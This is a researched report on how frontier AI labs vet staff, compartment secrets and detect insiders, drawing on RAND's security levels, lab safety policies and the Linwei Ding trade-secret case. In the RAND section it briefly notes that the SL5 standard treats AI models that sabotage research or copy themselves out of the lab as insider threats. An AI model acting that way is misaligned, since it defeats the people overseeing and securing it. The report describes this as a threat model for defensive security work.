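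Lyons's own testimony gives another reason for disclosure. He said that researchers recruited through Chinese talent programs, which offer scientists money and posts, often don't know that the organization behind the offer works for China's government. An honest researcher in that position could explain what happened, but only if the lab tells him what it has found. The US government itself gives people its reasons in writing before rejecting them, though it can withhold classified details.

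"Prevents" also overstates what the law does. Its main duties apply to reports from outside firms, so a lab's own investigators have more freedom, although they must generally hand over public records they collect about someone. An employer that already suspects misconduct doesn't have to give advance notice or get permission. The law also lets an outside firm protect many of its confidential sources. A lab that violates the law can still be sued for $10,000 or the applicant's actual losses, whichever is greater, which may make its lawyers cautious.

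In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel propose a smaller change than Lyons does. They suggest that Congress could override state procedures only for defined sensitive AI jobs and leave the other protections in place. A good version would require the lab to tell applicants what it believes about them but let it withhold how it found out. For example, the lab would have to tell an applicant that it believes they worked for a military institute, but could withhold the name of the database it used.

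### Why most people flagged are innocent

Even an accurate check will mostly flag honest people when spies are rare. If a lab had 5,000 staff and 5 of them were spies, a check that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag 4 spies and about 250 honest employees. Only about one flagged person in 64 would be a spy.

These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many spies work at any lab. Fewer spies would make the result worse, since screening a lab with one spy would still produce about 250 false alarms. The lab could refuse to employ anyone it flags, but it would lose a twentieth of its honest staff. If it investigates them all, its investigators will clear one innocent person after another and may start to assume that the next is innocent too.

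A second test helps if it measures something different, so that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If both tests flag people for having relatives in China, the second will mostly repeat the first one's errors. Suppose the lab gives everyone flagged a second test that has the same accuracy but makes unrelated mistakes. About 3 spies and 12 or 13 innocent people would fail both, so roughly one in five of the remaining suspects would be a spy. But nearly two of the original five spies would have passed one of the tests.

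The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, did a similar calculation in their 2003 report on the polygraph. The polygraph records breathing, heart activity and sweating while a person answers questions, and the CIA and the NSA use it to screen applicants and staff. The Academies imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and assumed that the test was more accurate than the evidence on screening supported. They then compared a strict setting, which catches most spies, with a lenient one, which flags fewer innocent people.

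| Hypothetical check | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged | Spies among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab of 5,000 with 5 spies; catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 4 | 1 | about 250 | 1 in 64 |
| Polygraph, 10,000 staff with 10 spies, strict setting | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| Polygraph, 10,000 staff with 10 spies, lenient setting | 2 | 8 | 39 | about 1 in 20 |

The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It accepted that the test might deter some people or lead them to confess, which is the best argument for keeping it. But guilty people can pass. Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow, and Ana Montes, a Pentagon intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, passed one.

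AI labs mostly can't use polygraph tests. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting that applicants or current staff take a lie-detector test. Government agencies are exempt, and some may test contractors' employees who do secret work.

The act has one exception that might matter to a lab. An employer investigating a specific loss, including one from industrial espionage, may ask an employee to take a polygraph test if the employee had access to what was lost and is reasonably suspected of involvement. The employee can refuse, and the employer can't dismiss him on the test result alone. A former CIA officer who is used to testing whole departments therefore couldn't do so at a lab.

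### Matching the checks to the access

Labs can reduce false alarms by reserving the most intrusive checks for people who could do the most damage. In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel propose this approach, which the government already uses for its own jobs. Most staff would need only a check of their citizenship or immigration status, to comply with export law, and a search for their names on government lists of restricted people and organizations.

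Such list searches are cheap and help a company obey the law. They will rarely catch a spy, because a competent intelligence service is unlikely to send someone the US government has already publicly named.

Staff who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, would also go through a review of their foreign contacts. Khawam and Schnabel take their example from arms-export rules, under which the review covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their citizens or agents, and business or financial ties. Nationality alone is not a reason to refuse access under these rules, but a Chinese researcher who phones her parents every Sunday has continuing contact with Chinese citizens. A lab that uses this test needs to ask the government's follow-up questions about closeness and pressure, or it will flag most of its immigrant staff.

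The few people who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the most scrutiny. They would complete a detailed questionnaire and accept continuous vetting. The lab would judge them by the factors in Directive 4, which include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial weakness.

If only 100 of the 5,000 employees in the earlier example have that level of access, the same check would wrongly flag about 5 of them, instead of 250 people across the company. Investigators could interview those 5 properly.

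The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants stricter checks for everyone. It takes its name from the highest of RAND's five security levels and wants labs to be able to withstand attacks from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft, came out in March. Contributors included people from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director, but being named on the draft doesn't mean that they or their companies endorse all of it.

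The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the government's, and the lab checks the answers against sources that a company can lawfully use. At the top two levels, the lab also interviews the employee and people who know them.

Employees with more access also have more obligations outside work. Those at the middle level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the next level must also give notice of travel, and weight custodians accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the lab. The lab repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, so the levels differ mainly in how thorough the checks are, not how frequent.

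Giving the long form to everyone could reveal a problem before an employee moves to a more sensitive job. But it would also collect a lot of private information about people who never work with a model, and someone would have to follow up each awkward answer. For ordinary staff, Khawam and Schnabel's lighter check seems better unless a lab expects spies to enter through junior jobs and work their way up.

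Both schemes' access rankings give most weight to people who can reach models, which is a weakness. A lab that follows either scheme should also count knowledge of its most valuable training methods as sensitive access.

The draft describes its program as the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against an attacker with up to $1 billion to spend. They say labs may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. They also do not settle how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard, a large gap for an industry that hires researchers worldwide.

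Other security specialists support better vetting but don't consider it a top priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organizations. The paper lists stronger background checks as a worthwhile project but not as one of the ten most important, which include hardware that protects model weights from theft and better sharing of information about attacks.

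*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers summarize their pre-hiring checks for high-risk jobs, but warns that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the danger from foreign agents. For that warning it cites the 2024 Axios article on insider threats rather than a study of how often vetting works. No lab has published figures that would show this.

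### Applicants under false identities

All of these checks assume that the applicant is who he claims to be. Anthropic warned investors about impostors, in a passage Constantin quotes, but gave no number and didn't say whether any were hired. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company feared such people would try to access its confidential information.

The best-documented impostors are North Korean remote workers. In May 2022, the FBI and the State and Treasury departments warned that North Korea had sent thousands of skilled IT workers abroad to earn money for its weapons programs, often by posing as people from other countries. In January 2025, the FBI said that some had copied their employers' source code and demanded money to keep it secret. An AI lab has reason to worry about such a worker even if he applied only for the salary.

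Accomplices in the United States make the deception easier. In July 2025, a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans get work at more than 300 American companies. She kept company laptops running in her home so that the workers, who controlled them from abroad, seemed to be in the country.

A standard background check can miss an applicant who uses a stolen identity. KnowBe4, a security training company, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean who used a real American's stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. He passed four video interviews, and the background check came back clean because it described the American. KnowBe4 discovered the problem only when malicious software appeared on the laptop it had sent him. The company said he had not accessed its data.

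A lab can verify identity better by checking that the same person appears at every stage. It can meet a finalist in person, compare their face with their passport and with recordings of earlier interviews, and hand over the laptop directly instead of mailing it. It can call former employers on numbers it finds independently, since an impostor may supply a friend's number. The FBI has recommended in-person hiring where possible, repeated identity checks for remote staff, and simple questions about where applicants say they have lived or studied. It also advises companies to look for phone numbers, email addresses and résumé text that several applicants share.

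Employers can also use E-Verify, a federal system that compares a new employee's details with government records. It is one of the few ways a private company can consult government files. However, it only checks whether the person may work in the United States, and someone using a stolen identity with correct details can pass.

North Koreans have also targeted honest applicants. *North Korean operatives running fake job portal targeting US AI firms* (Lyngaas, 2025) describes a recruitment site on which they advertised a fictional job connected with Claude, Anthropic's model. Validin, the security firm that found the site, said its makers wanted to control candidates' computers before the candidates joined a company. Validin's chief executive did not know of any victims, but noted that people secretly looking for a new job are unlikely to report something odd.

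A lab could vet such a candidate thoroughly and find nothing, because the candidate has done nothing wrong. It can protect itself by keeping new employees' personal computers off its network. Careful identity checks also don't stop a plant who applies under his own name, because he can present a real passport and degree and come to the office for every interview.

### Whether the government will help

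The most useful help would come from agencies that can search files a lab can't see. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, warnings about threats, joint tests of companies' defenses and research the companies couldn't do alone.

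Under this wording, the agencies could meet the deadline, which fell on October 3, 2026, by sharing threat warnings without checking any applicants. The memorandum provides no money of its own and gives companies no right to demand help. It also doesn't require officials to announce a partnership, so they may have met the deadline without saying so publicly. Even a general announcement would not prove that they had vetted anyone.

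Khawam and Schnabel suggest in Just Security that the government could keep sensitive information to itself and send the lab only a recommendation about someone's access. This would avoid Lyons's objection to sharing a counterintelligence report with an applicant, but the lab would not know whether officials had found a payment from a spy agency or only a cousin in the army. Unless the government added an appeals process, a rejected researcher would have less chance to respond than someone denied a security clearance.

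Labs may also hesitate because they could end up giving the names of employees in their most sensitive jobs to officials who are trying to change their policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's security partnerships as voluntary, but also notes that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

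## Limiting what each employee can reach

Vetting misses some untrustworthy people, so governments also limit how much any approved person could give away. They divide their secrets and give each person access only to what their job requires, a practice called compartmentation. AI labs have begun to copy it. It works better for model weights than for research ideas, because few employees need to handle the weights, while ideas are hard to improve if researchers can't discuss them.

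### How governments divide secrets

A US security clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information, but to see a particular secret they also need a reason connected with their work, which officials call a "need to know". An analyst who studies North Korea's army can't open files on American submarines just because she has a Top Secret clearance.

Agencies keep their most sensitive intelligence in compartments, each with a codeword and a list of approved people. Before an employee joins one, a security officer explains its rules and has the employee sign another secrecy agreement. Officials call this being "read in". From then on, the employee may not discuss the work with anyone outside the compartment, whatever clearance that person holds.

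Staff usually have to handle this material in soundproofed rooms with controlled entry, and leave their phones outside. For some tasks, agencies also require two authorized people to act together. The US military applies this rule to nuclear weapons, and the NSA extended it to some system administrators after Snowden's leaks.

The government has never settled how strictly to compartmentalize information. The 9/11 Commission found that agencies had kept information from others that needed it, and urged them to share more. Afterward, Snowden and then Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician, leaked secrets that their technical jobs gave them access to.

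### Protecting the weights

A lab can copy most of these measures without special legal powers, because it controls its own buildings and accounts. If it rents computers, it also depends on the cloud company to limit what the cloud company's own employees can reach.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the usual starting point, recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Each extra copy needs its own protection, because a thief could steal whichever one is least protected. The report also recommends reducing the number of people authorized to access the weights.

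Limiting how many employees can copy the weights lowers the chance that a foreign service recruits one who can. Suppose the service has a 1 in 1,000 chance of recruiting each employee, and each attempt is independent. If 1,000 employees can copy the weights, the chance that it recruits at least one is about 63 percent. If only 30 can, the chance is about 3 percent. If two people must also approve every copy, the service has to recruit two of those 30, and the chance falls to about 0.04 percent.

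These odds are invented, and they understate the defender's risk because an intelligence service that learns who the 30 are will concentrate on them. Joint approval also protects little if the second person approves every request without reading it.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts the number of authorized people to perhaps a few dozen or fewer. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Labs can settle part of this dispute with software that lets hundreds of researchers run a model and study its answers but allows very few people to copy or move the weights.

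Labs can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to leave, which gives the security team time to notice. The experts disagreed about this measure too, with some calling it extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others calling it ineffective and very disruptive. A limit is easiest to set on systems that send out only text, because even many answers take up little space compared with the weights.

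### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report also introduced the security levels that labs and policymakers now use. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, 6 government security specialists and 2 specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. Five of these are forms of human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and placing an applicant inside the company.

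The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation and estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method. The estimates differed widely between classes. For example, RAND gives an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the most capable states more than an 80 percent chance. Each security level describes the protection needed against one class and includes everything required at the levels below it.

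| Level | Attackers it should stop | What RAND asks for regarding insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training; access limited to what the job needs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; logs of all sensitive actions; no claim to stop insiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | An insider-risk program; approval by several people; software that makes copying harder; tests in which hired attackers play insiders |
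| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | A stronger insider-risk program; occasional tests of employees' integrity; no personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; a network cut off from the outside world; protection equal to that of Top Secret compartments |

The step from SL2 to SL3 is the important one for protecting against insiders. RAND says that SL2 does not cover insider threats and that they are among the biggest risks at that level. A company could therefore fully meet SL2 and still have its weights stolen by a single disgruntled engineer.

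The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

The SL5 Task Force has since tried to turn the highest level into instructions that a lab can follow. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its standard as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security measures, so that organizations that already use the catalog can see what else they need. The June 2026 version lists 43 measures and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to prepare. The standard's *Threat model* covers research and software as well as weights. The insiders it covers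 include AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab.

There is little public evidence of where the labs stand on this scale. RAND said in its May 2024 report that the report's main recommendations were not widely in use, although labs could adopt all of them within a year. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights. A lab that allows this falls short of SL2, but she named no company and expected the practice to fade.

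### What the labs are reported to do

Most public information about compartments at OpenAI comes from one Financial Times article in July 2025, which relied partly on unnamed people close to the company. Many outlets repeated the article, but that does not independently confirm it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI put sensitive projects in "tents", and only employees who had been read in could see their code and data. Dataconomy's *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (2025) adds that while OpenAI was developing o1, an earlier model, only approved team members could discuss it in shared office space. This closely resembles a government compartment, except that a lab can only discipline or sue an employee who breaks the rule, while someone who leaks a classified secret may go to prison.

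OpenAI also reportedly installed fingerprint locks on some rooms and kept part of its technology on computers with no outside connection. Its other internal systems blocked connections to the internet unless someone had approved them. This default matters because a security team can't list every website a thief might send a file to, while the few connections a training system needs are easier to list.

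OpenAI confirmed little of this. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* quotes a spokesperson who said that OpenAI was investing heavily in security and privacy, and reports that the company said it was not responding to a particular breach. But a person close to the security team said in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* that an episode involving DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made OpenAI "much more rigorous".

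OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation, which needs only access to a model's answers. Fingerprint locks and tents protect against a different kind of theft and can't prevent distillation. The episode may still have persuaded executives that Chinese competitors wanted their technology.

Constantin relays a November 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI uses turnstiles and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. This separation could stop an engineer without access to the executive area from hiding a recorder there, which is roughly what prosecutors accuse Alfozan of doing. Meta's Superintelligence Lab reportedly occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

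Meta's arrangement is simple to enforce because checking badges is easier than policing conversations. But it doesn't distinguish among the people inside the building, so a researcher recruited by a foreign intelligence service could still learn from any colleague there unless the lab also divides the work. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses access controls but did not describe them.

Anthropic had given more detail in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. It said that access to the model's weights required approval from two people, and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. Both are among the measures RAND recommended. The company's statement is better evidence than an anonymous account of an office, though it doesn't show how well the controls work.

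### Which insiders the labs promise to stop

The labs' published safety policies set security requirements for their more dangerous models, and some openly state the limits of those requirements. Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, so that the security standard for that model no longer covered "sophisticated insiders" or insiders working under a foreign state's control. The policy counted employees as sophisticated if they had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

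Anthropic's 2025 security standard aimed to stop criminals, corporate spies and most employees, but it excluded the insiders best placed to steal the model weights, such as a recruited engineer. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so this exclusion may no longer apply.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale of security levels. Its September 2025 version recommends protection in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Because RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, Google could follow its recommendation for a model that helps with weapons and still be unprepared for an employee who tries to steal it. Google may well do more in practice, given its long experience with counter-espionage.

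OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for limiting each employee's access to what their job requires and dividing sensitive duties among several people. It describes these as good practices but doesn't specify which insiders OpenAI expects to stop. That makes it harder to show that OpenAI has broken a promise, and harder for outsiders to judge how much protection the promise offers.

All three documents are voluntary commitments that the companies can rewrite. Anthropic's change is the most instructive because the company narrowed its standard just before a model had to meet it. The more generous explanation is that Anthropic preferred an honest description to a claim it couldn't support, but it may instead have narrowed the standard because of the deadline. The public record doesn't rule out either explanation.

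### Why ideas are harder to contain

RAND extended its scale to research methods in 2026. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts and counted 44 ways for these methods to leak. A method may exist in code, in slides and in several people's memories. A lab can lock up a server that holds the weights, but researchers who know a method still know it when they leave work.

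Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, is simple enough that an expert could have explained it in casual conversation before its inventors published it. An idea can also be worth more than a single model, because a rival with enough chips can use it to train several generations of models.

AI tools can also bypass access limits. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may show an employee work from a project they haven't joined, so a lab has to restrict the assistant as well as the person using it. At the fourth of their five levels for protecting ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems, which could be hard on engineers who use them all day.

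In a hypothetical case from the report, one team at a lab has a training recipe that needs much less computing power than its competitors' methods. Dr. Chen works on another team that chooses training data and needs to know how different data affects the recipe.

With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen saves it on her laptop. At the second level, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of how the results depend on the data. She can do her job without learning the recipe, and the exchange takes little more than a conversation between managers.

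At the third level, the recipe has a codeword and a formal list of people who may see it. Someone on the list writes the summary, and a monitoring system records the transfer. At the fourth level, two people must approve Dr. Chen's request, and her copy has a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. The two teams also store their work under separate encryption keys, so a hacker who takes over her systems still can't read the recipe.

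At the fifth level, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question to an administrator, two researchers in a secure building write an answer, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then carry the answer to her on a removable drive. This would make spying very difficult, but even a short follow-up question could require repeating the whole process.

Dr. Chen's question is also easy, because a colleague can answer it with a summary. But suppose the lab trains a model on the data she chose and the result is worse than expected. The fault could lie in her data, the recipe, or the software that divides the work among thousands of chips. Each team can check its own part and find nothing wrong if the problem comes from how two parts interact. Dr. Chen may need access to all three compartments to find it, because she can't know in advance which details will matter.

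The lab could give her that access until she finds the fault and then close her accounts, but she would still know what she had learned. At the fifth level the lab couldn't give her even temporary access, because people in the most sensitive compartments may belong to only one at a time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is a particular problem for AI research, where people often combine ideas from several areas.

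Somebody has to understand how the parts fit together. Dividing work into compartments reduces the number of people who do, but it makes them more attractive targets for a foreign intelligence service.

### What compartments cost

OpenAI's staff reportedly ran into this problem soon after the company introduced the tents. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". A researcher who needed one result from a project had to join the whole project or go without. SiliconANGLE repeats a report that the restrictions made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development.

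OpenAI later loosened the system. The same person said that more people were being given access to what they needed, but not to everything else. This is closer to how government compartments are supposed to work, and suggests that OpenAI's first compartments were too large. With smaller compartments, the lab can share less information each time it grants access, but someone has to maintain the access list for each one and answer requests.

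Neither OpenAI nor Meta has published figures on how much research time is lost to its barriers. Such a figure would be hard to produce, because a lab can count the days spent waiting for approval but not the ideas missed because researchers didn't talk to each other. The evidence from staff is also one-sided, since they notice the delays that barriers cause but can't see the thefts that barriers may have prevented.

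General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, kept most workers from knowing anything beyond their own tasks. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that staff at the Oak Ridge plant didn't know that storing too much uranium in one place could start a chain reaction, because the Army hadn't told them what the uranium was for. Los Alamos had to send him to explain the danger. An AI lab could make a similar mistake if it didn't tell the people who test a model for dangerous behavior how another team had trained it.

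At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let scientists discuss problems across divisions. They designed two kinds of bomb in little more than two years. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Open discussion probably helped both the project and the spy, so this history doesn't fully support either side of the argument over limiting access.

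Experts' views still differ partly by profession. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted whether shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential for defending against states. The intelligence veterans know firsthand about attacks that others have only read about. They also come from organizations that can accept slow work more easily than a company whose competitors release a new model every few months.

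The two sides disagreed more about whether the secrets were worth protecting than about the facts. Their worth depends partly on how long they will stay secret. According to the report, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A lab gains little by protecting a method for three years if its competitors will discover it in six months, and it may lose its lead if the protection slows its own researchers.

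The report's second level seems a sensible minimum for most research, because a summary from one team leader to another takes little effort and keeps the full recipe out of a crowded chat channel. Formal compartments make sense for the few methods that a rival could use immediately but is unlikely to discover alone. The fifth level goes much further and would ban remote work, restrict travel and possibly house staff on site. It would also admit only people cleared by a single government, and many of the researchers who invented the methods could not get that clearance.

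## Spotting insiders and outside approaches

Even a small compartment contains people who could betray it, so governments watch approved employees for signs of misused access and ask colleagues to report behavior that computers can't record. AI labs can adopt most of these measures. Google already had many of them in place when Linwei Ding, one of its engineers, began copying AI secrets in May 2022, but it took more than a year and a half to discover the copying.

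### How a government program works

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. The order requires federal agencies with classified computer networks to run a program for detecting insider threats and to put a senior official in charge of protecting the information on those networks. The White House issued minimum standards for these programs in November 2012.

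The senior official needs enough rank to make other departments hand over their records. Suppose an employee gets a bad performance review, takes a foreign trip without reporting it, and starts printing files on weekends. The personnel office knows about the review, the security office may hear about the trip, and computer logs show the printing. Each event has an innocent explanation, so no department raises an alarm. An insider-risk program gives all three records to one analyst, who can see that they concern the same person in the same month.

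The analyst then has to find out what is going on. The standards require training in counterintelligence, privacy law and the handling of records about colleagues. If the employee is drinking heavily, the analyst can refer the matter to the personnel office, but signs of espionage go to the FBI. Since 1994, a law passed after the Ames case has required agencies to tell the FBI immediately if classified information may have reached a foreign power.

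Private companies have similar duties under 32 CFR Part 117, the federal rule for contractors that handle classified information. The rule applies to companies with a facility clearance, which is a government decision that a company may do classified work. These companies must appoint a senior official for insider threats, combine the relevant information they hold, train their cleared staff every year and monitor their classified computers. They must also report suspicious contacts to the DCSA and possible espionage to the FBI.

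The rule applies only to labs with a facility clearance, and it mainly covers their cleared employees and classified systems. Such a lab could therefore pass a government inspection without monitoring the commercial servers on which it trains its models.

A lab can still copy the design voluntarily, because it owns the badge readers, computers and personnel files. But it lacks the government's border records, so it may have to rely on employees to report their own foreign trips.

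### What Google noticed about Linwei Ding

Google had a pooled system of this kind. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), the company gathered badge scans, login records and network addresses in one database, which software and human analysts reviewed regularly. If an employee's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door somewhere else, the system was supposed to alert the security team. Prosecutors had a reason to describe the system favorably, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

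The dates below come from the indictment, The Wire China's account of the trial and the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to spring 2023 | Uploaded confidential files to a personal account | Logged his activity but did not notice the theft |
| June 2022 | Received an offer to become technology chief of Rongshu, a Beijing startup | Ding never told Google about Rongshu |
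| October 29, 2022 to March 25, 2023 | Stayed in China and met investors for Rongshu | Did not learn why he was there |
| By May 30, 2023 | Founded Zhisuan, his own company in China | Ding never told Google about Zhisuan |
| November 24, 2023 | Pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, citing his work at Google | Did not notice, although the organizer published a summary the next day |
| December 2, 2023 | Uploaded more files | Detected the upload |
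| December 8, 2023 | Told an investigator that he wasn't leaving, and signed a statement that he had deleted Google's files | Closed the case |
| December 14 to 26, 2023 | Booked a one-way flight to Beijing, then resigned | Did not know about the flight |
| December 28 to 29, 2023 | Tried to open many internal documents | Heard about the Beijing pitch from an outsider, suspended his access and found the old uploads |
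| January 4 to 6, 2024 | Was due to fly on January 7 | Collected his devices and called the FBI, which searched his home on January 6 |

Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government's count of what he took had risen to 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages by the time of the trial. More than 2,000 of those pages contained trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

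Google came closest to catching Ding on December 8. Bradley Fuller, the investigator, spoke to him by video at 9 a.m. California time and noticed that the room was very dark. Fuller thought Ding wasn't in the office but didn't know he was in China, where it was 1 a.m. Ding's badge record would have indicated that he was in the office. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* quotes the indictment's account of another employee scanning Ding's badge on December 4, 6 and 8.

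Fuller was looking into 66 files, some of which contained information about Google employees, which made Google suspect that Ding was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. Ding said he had kept the files as evidence of his work, and Fuller accepted his signed promise. But Google's systems already had records of the earlier uploads, and investigators found them three weeks later, as soon as they searched his network history. The Justice Department says Ding copied the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did it after signing the promise.

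Matt Linton, another member of Google's security team, testified that Ding had copied documents in a way that removed the labels the monitoring software checked for. The software also recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, far too many for anyone to read, and a rule that flagged only one in 10,000 would still produce 600 alerts daily.

That explains why Google missed the uploads in 2022 better than why it missed them in December 2023, when an investigator had Ding's name and needed to search only one person's records. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, called Google's insider-threat work "horrific", though he had the benefit of hindsight. Closing the case without looking at Ding's earlier uploads is hard to defend, even though a company of Google's size must question many departing employees about files.

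Google moved faster once it had the tip, suspending Ding's network access within an hour, but it didn't fully lock his laptop until the next morning. Shortly before the lockout, he deleted thousands of files. The laptop's logs recorded the deletions, so prosecutors could use them at trial.

The jury convicted Ding on January 29, 2026, of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding had China's government in mind when he took the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. His dealings with state-linked organizations came months later. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that Ding had merely "developed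 an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by the end of 2023.

On September 1, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge thought it did not reflect how serious the crime was (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

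The Ding case is strong evidence that an ambitious employee can steal AI secrets, and much weaker evidence of Chinese state spying. Some press reports say Ding gave the material to China, but prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that he had sent the files to anyone.

### What labs teach about outside approaches

Ding copied Google's files without an outsider having to trick him. Other employees may be befriended by people who hide their motives, and labs now train staff to notice. The Wall Street Journal described OpenAI's sessions in an October 2026 article that Mint republished. OpenAI warns that outsiders may offer money, listen to conversations in cafés or try to seduce employees. Its training also includes an encounter at a playground, but there is no public evidence that it took place. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings.

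Some of the advice is meant to keep strangers from identifying or overhearing a target. OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to use screen filters on public transport. It also tells them to wipe whiteboards after meetings, in case a foreign service has recruited a cleaner or kitchen worker.

In another training story, a foreign intelligence service sent a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia. When he turned her away, it sent a red-haired woman and then a young man. An employee who has refused one approach should still report it, because the next person sent may appeal to them more.

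This has happened at technology companies. In 2022, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he took hundreds of thousands of dollars to pass on private information about users who criticized the kingdom. Training about cafés and screen filters would not have stopped him, but it might have made a colleague curious about his new contacts.

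In a Defense Department study, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), Katherine Herbig examined 173 cases since 1947 and found that two-thirds of the spies who began after 1990 had volunteered. Training staff to be wary of approaches from strangers could have helped only with the remaining third. Four in five of the post-1990 spies received no money, so a search for unexplained wealth would have missed most of them. A sizable minority of the people in the study had recently been through a personal crisis such as a divorce, which a manager is more likely to notice than a computer.

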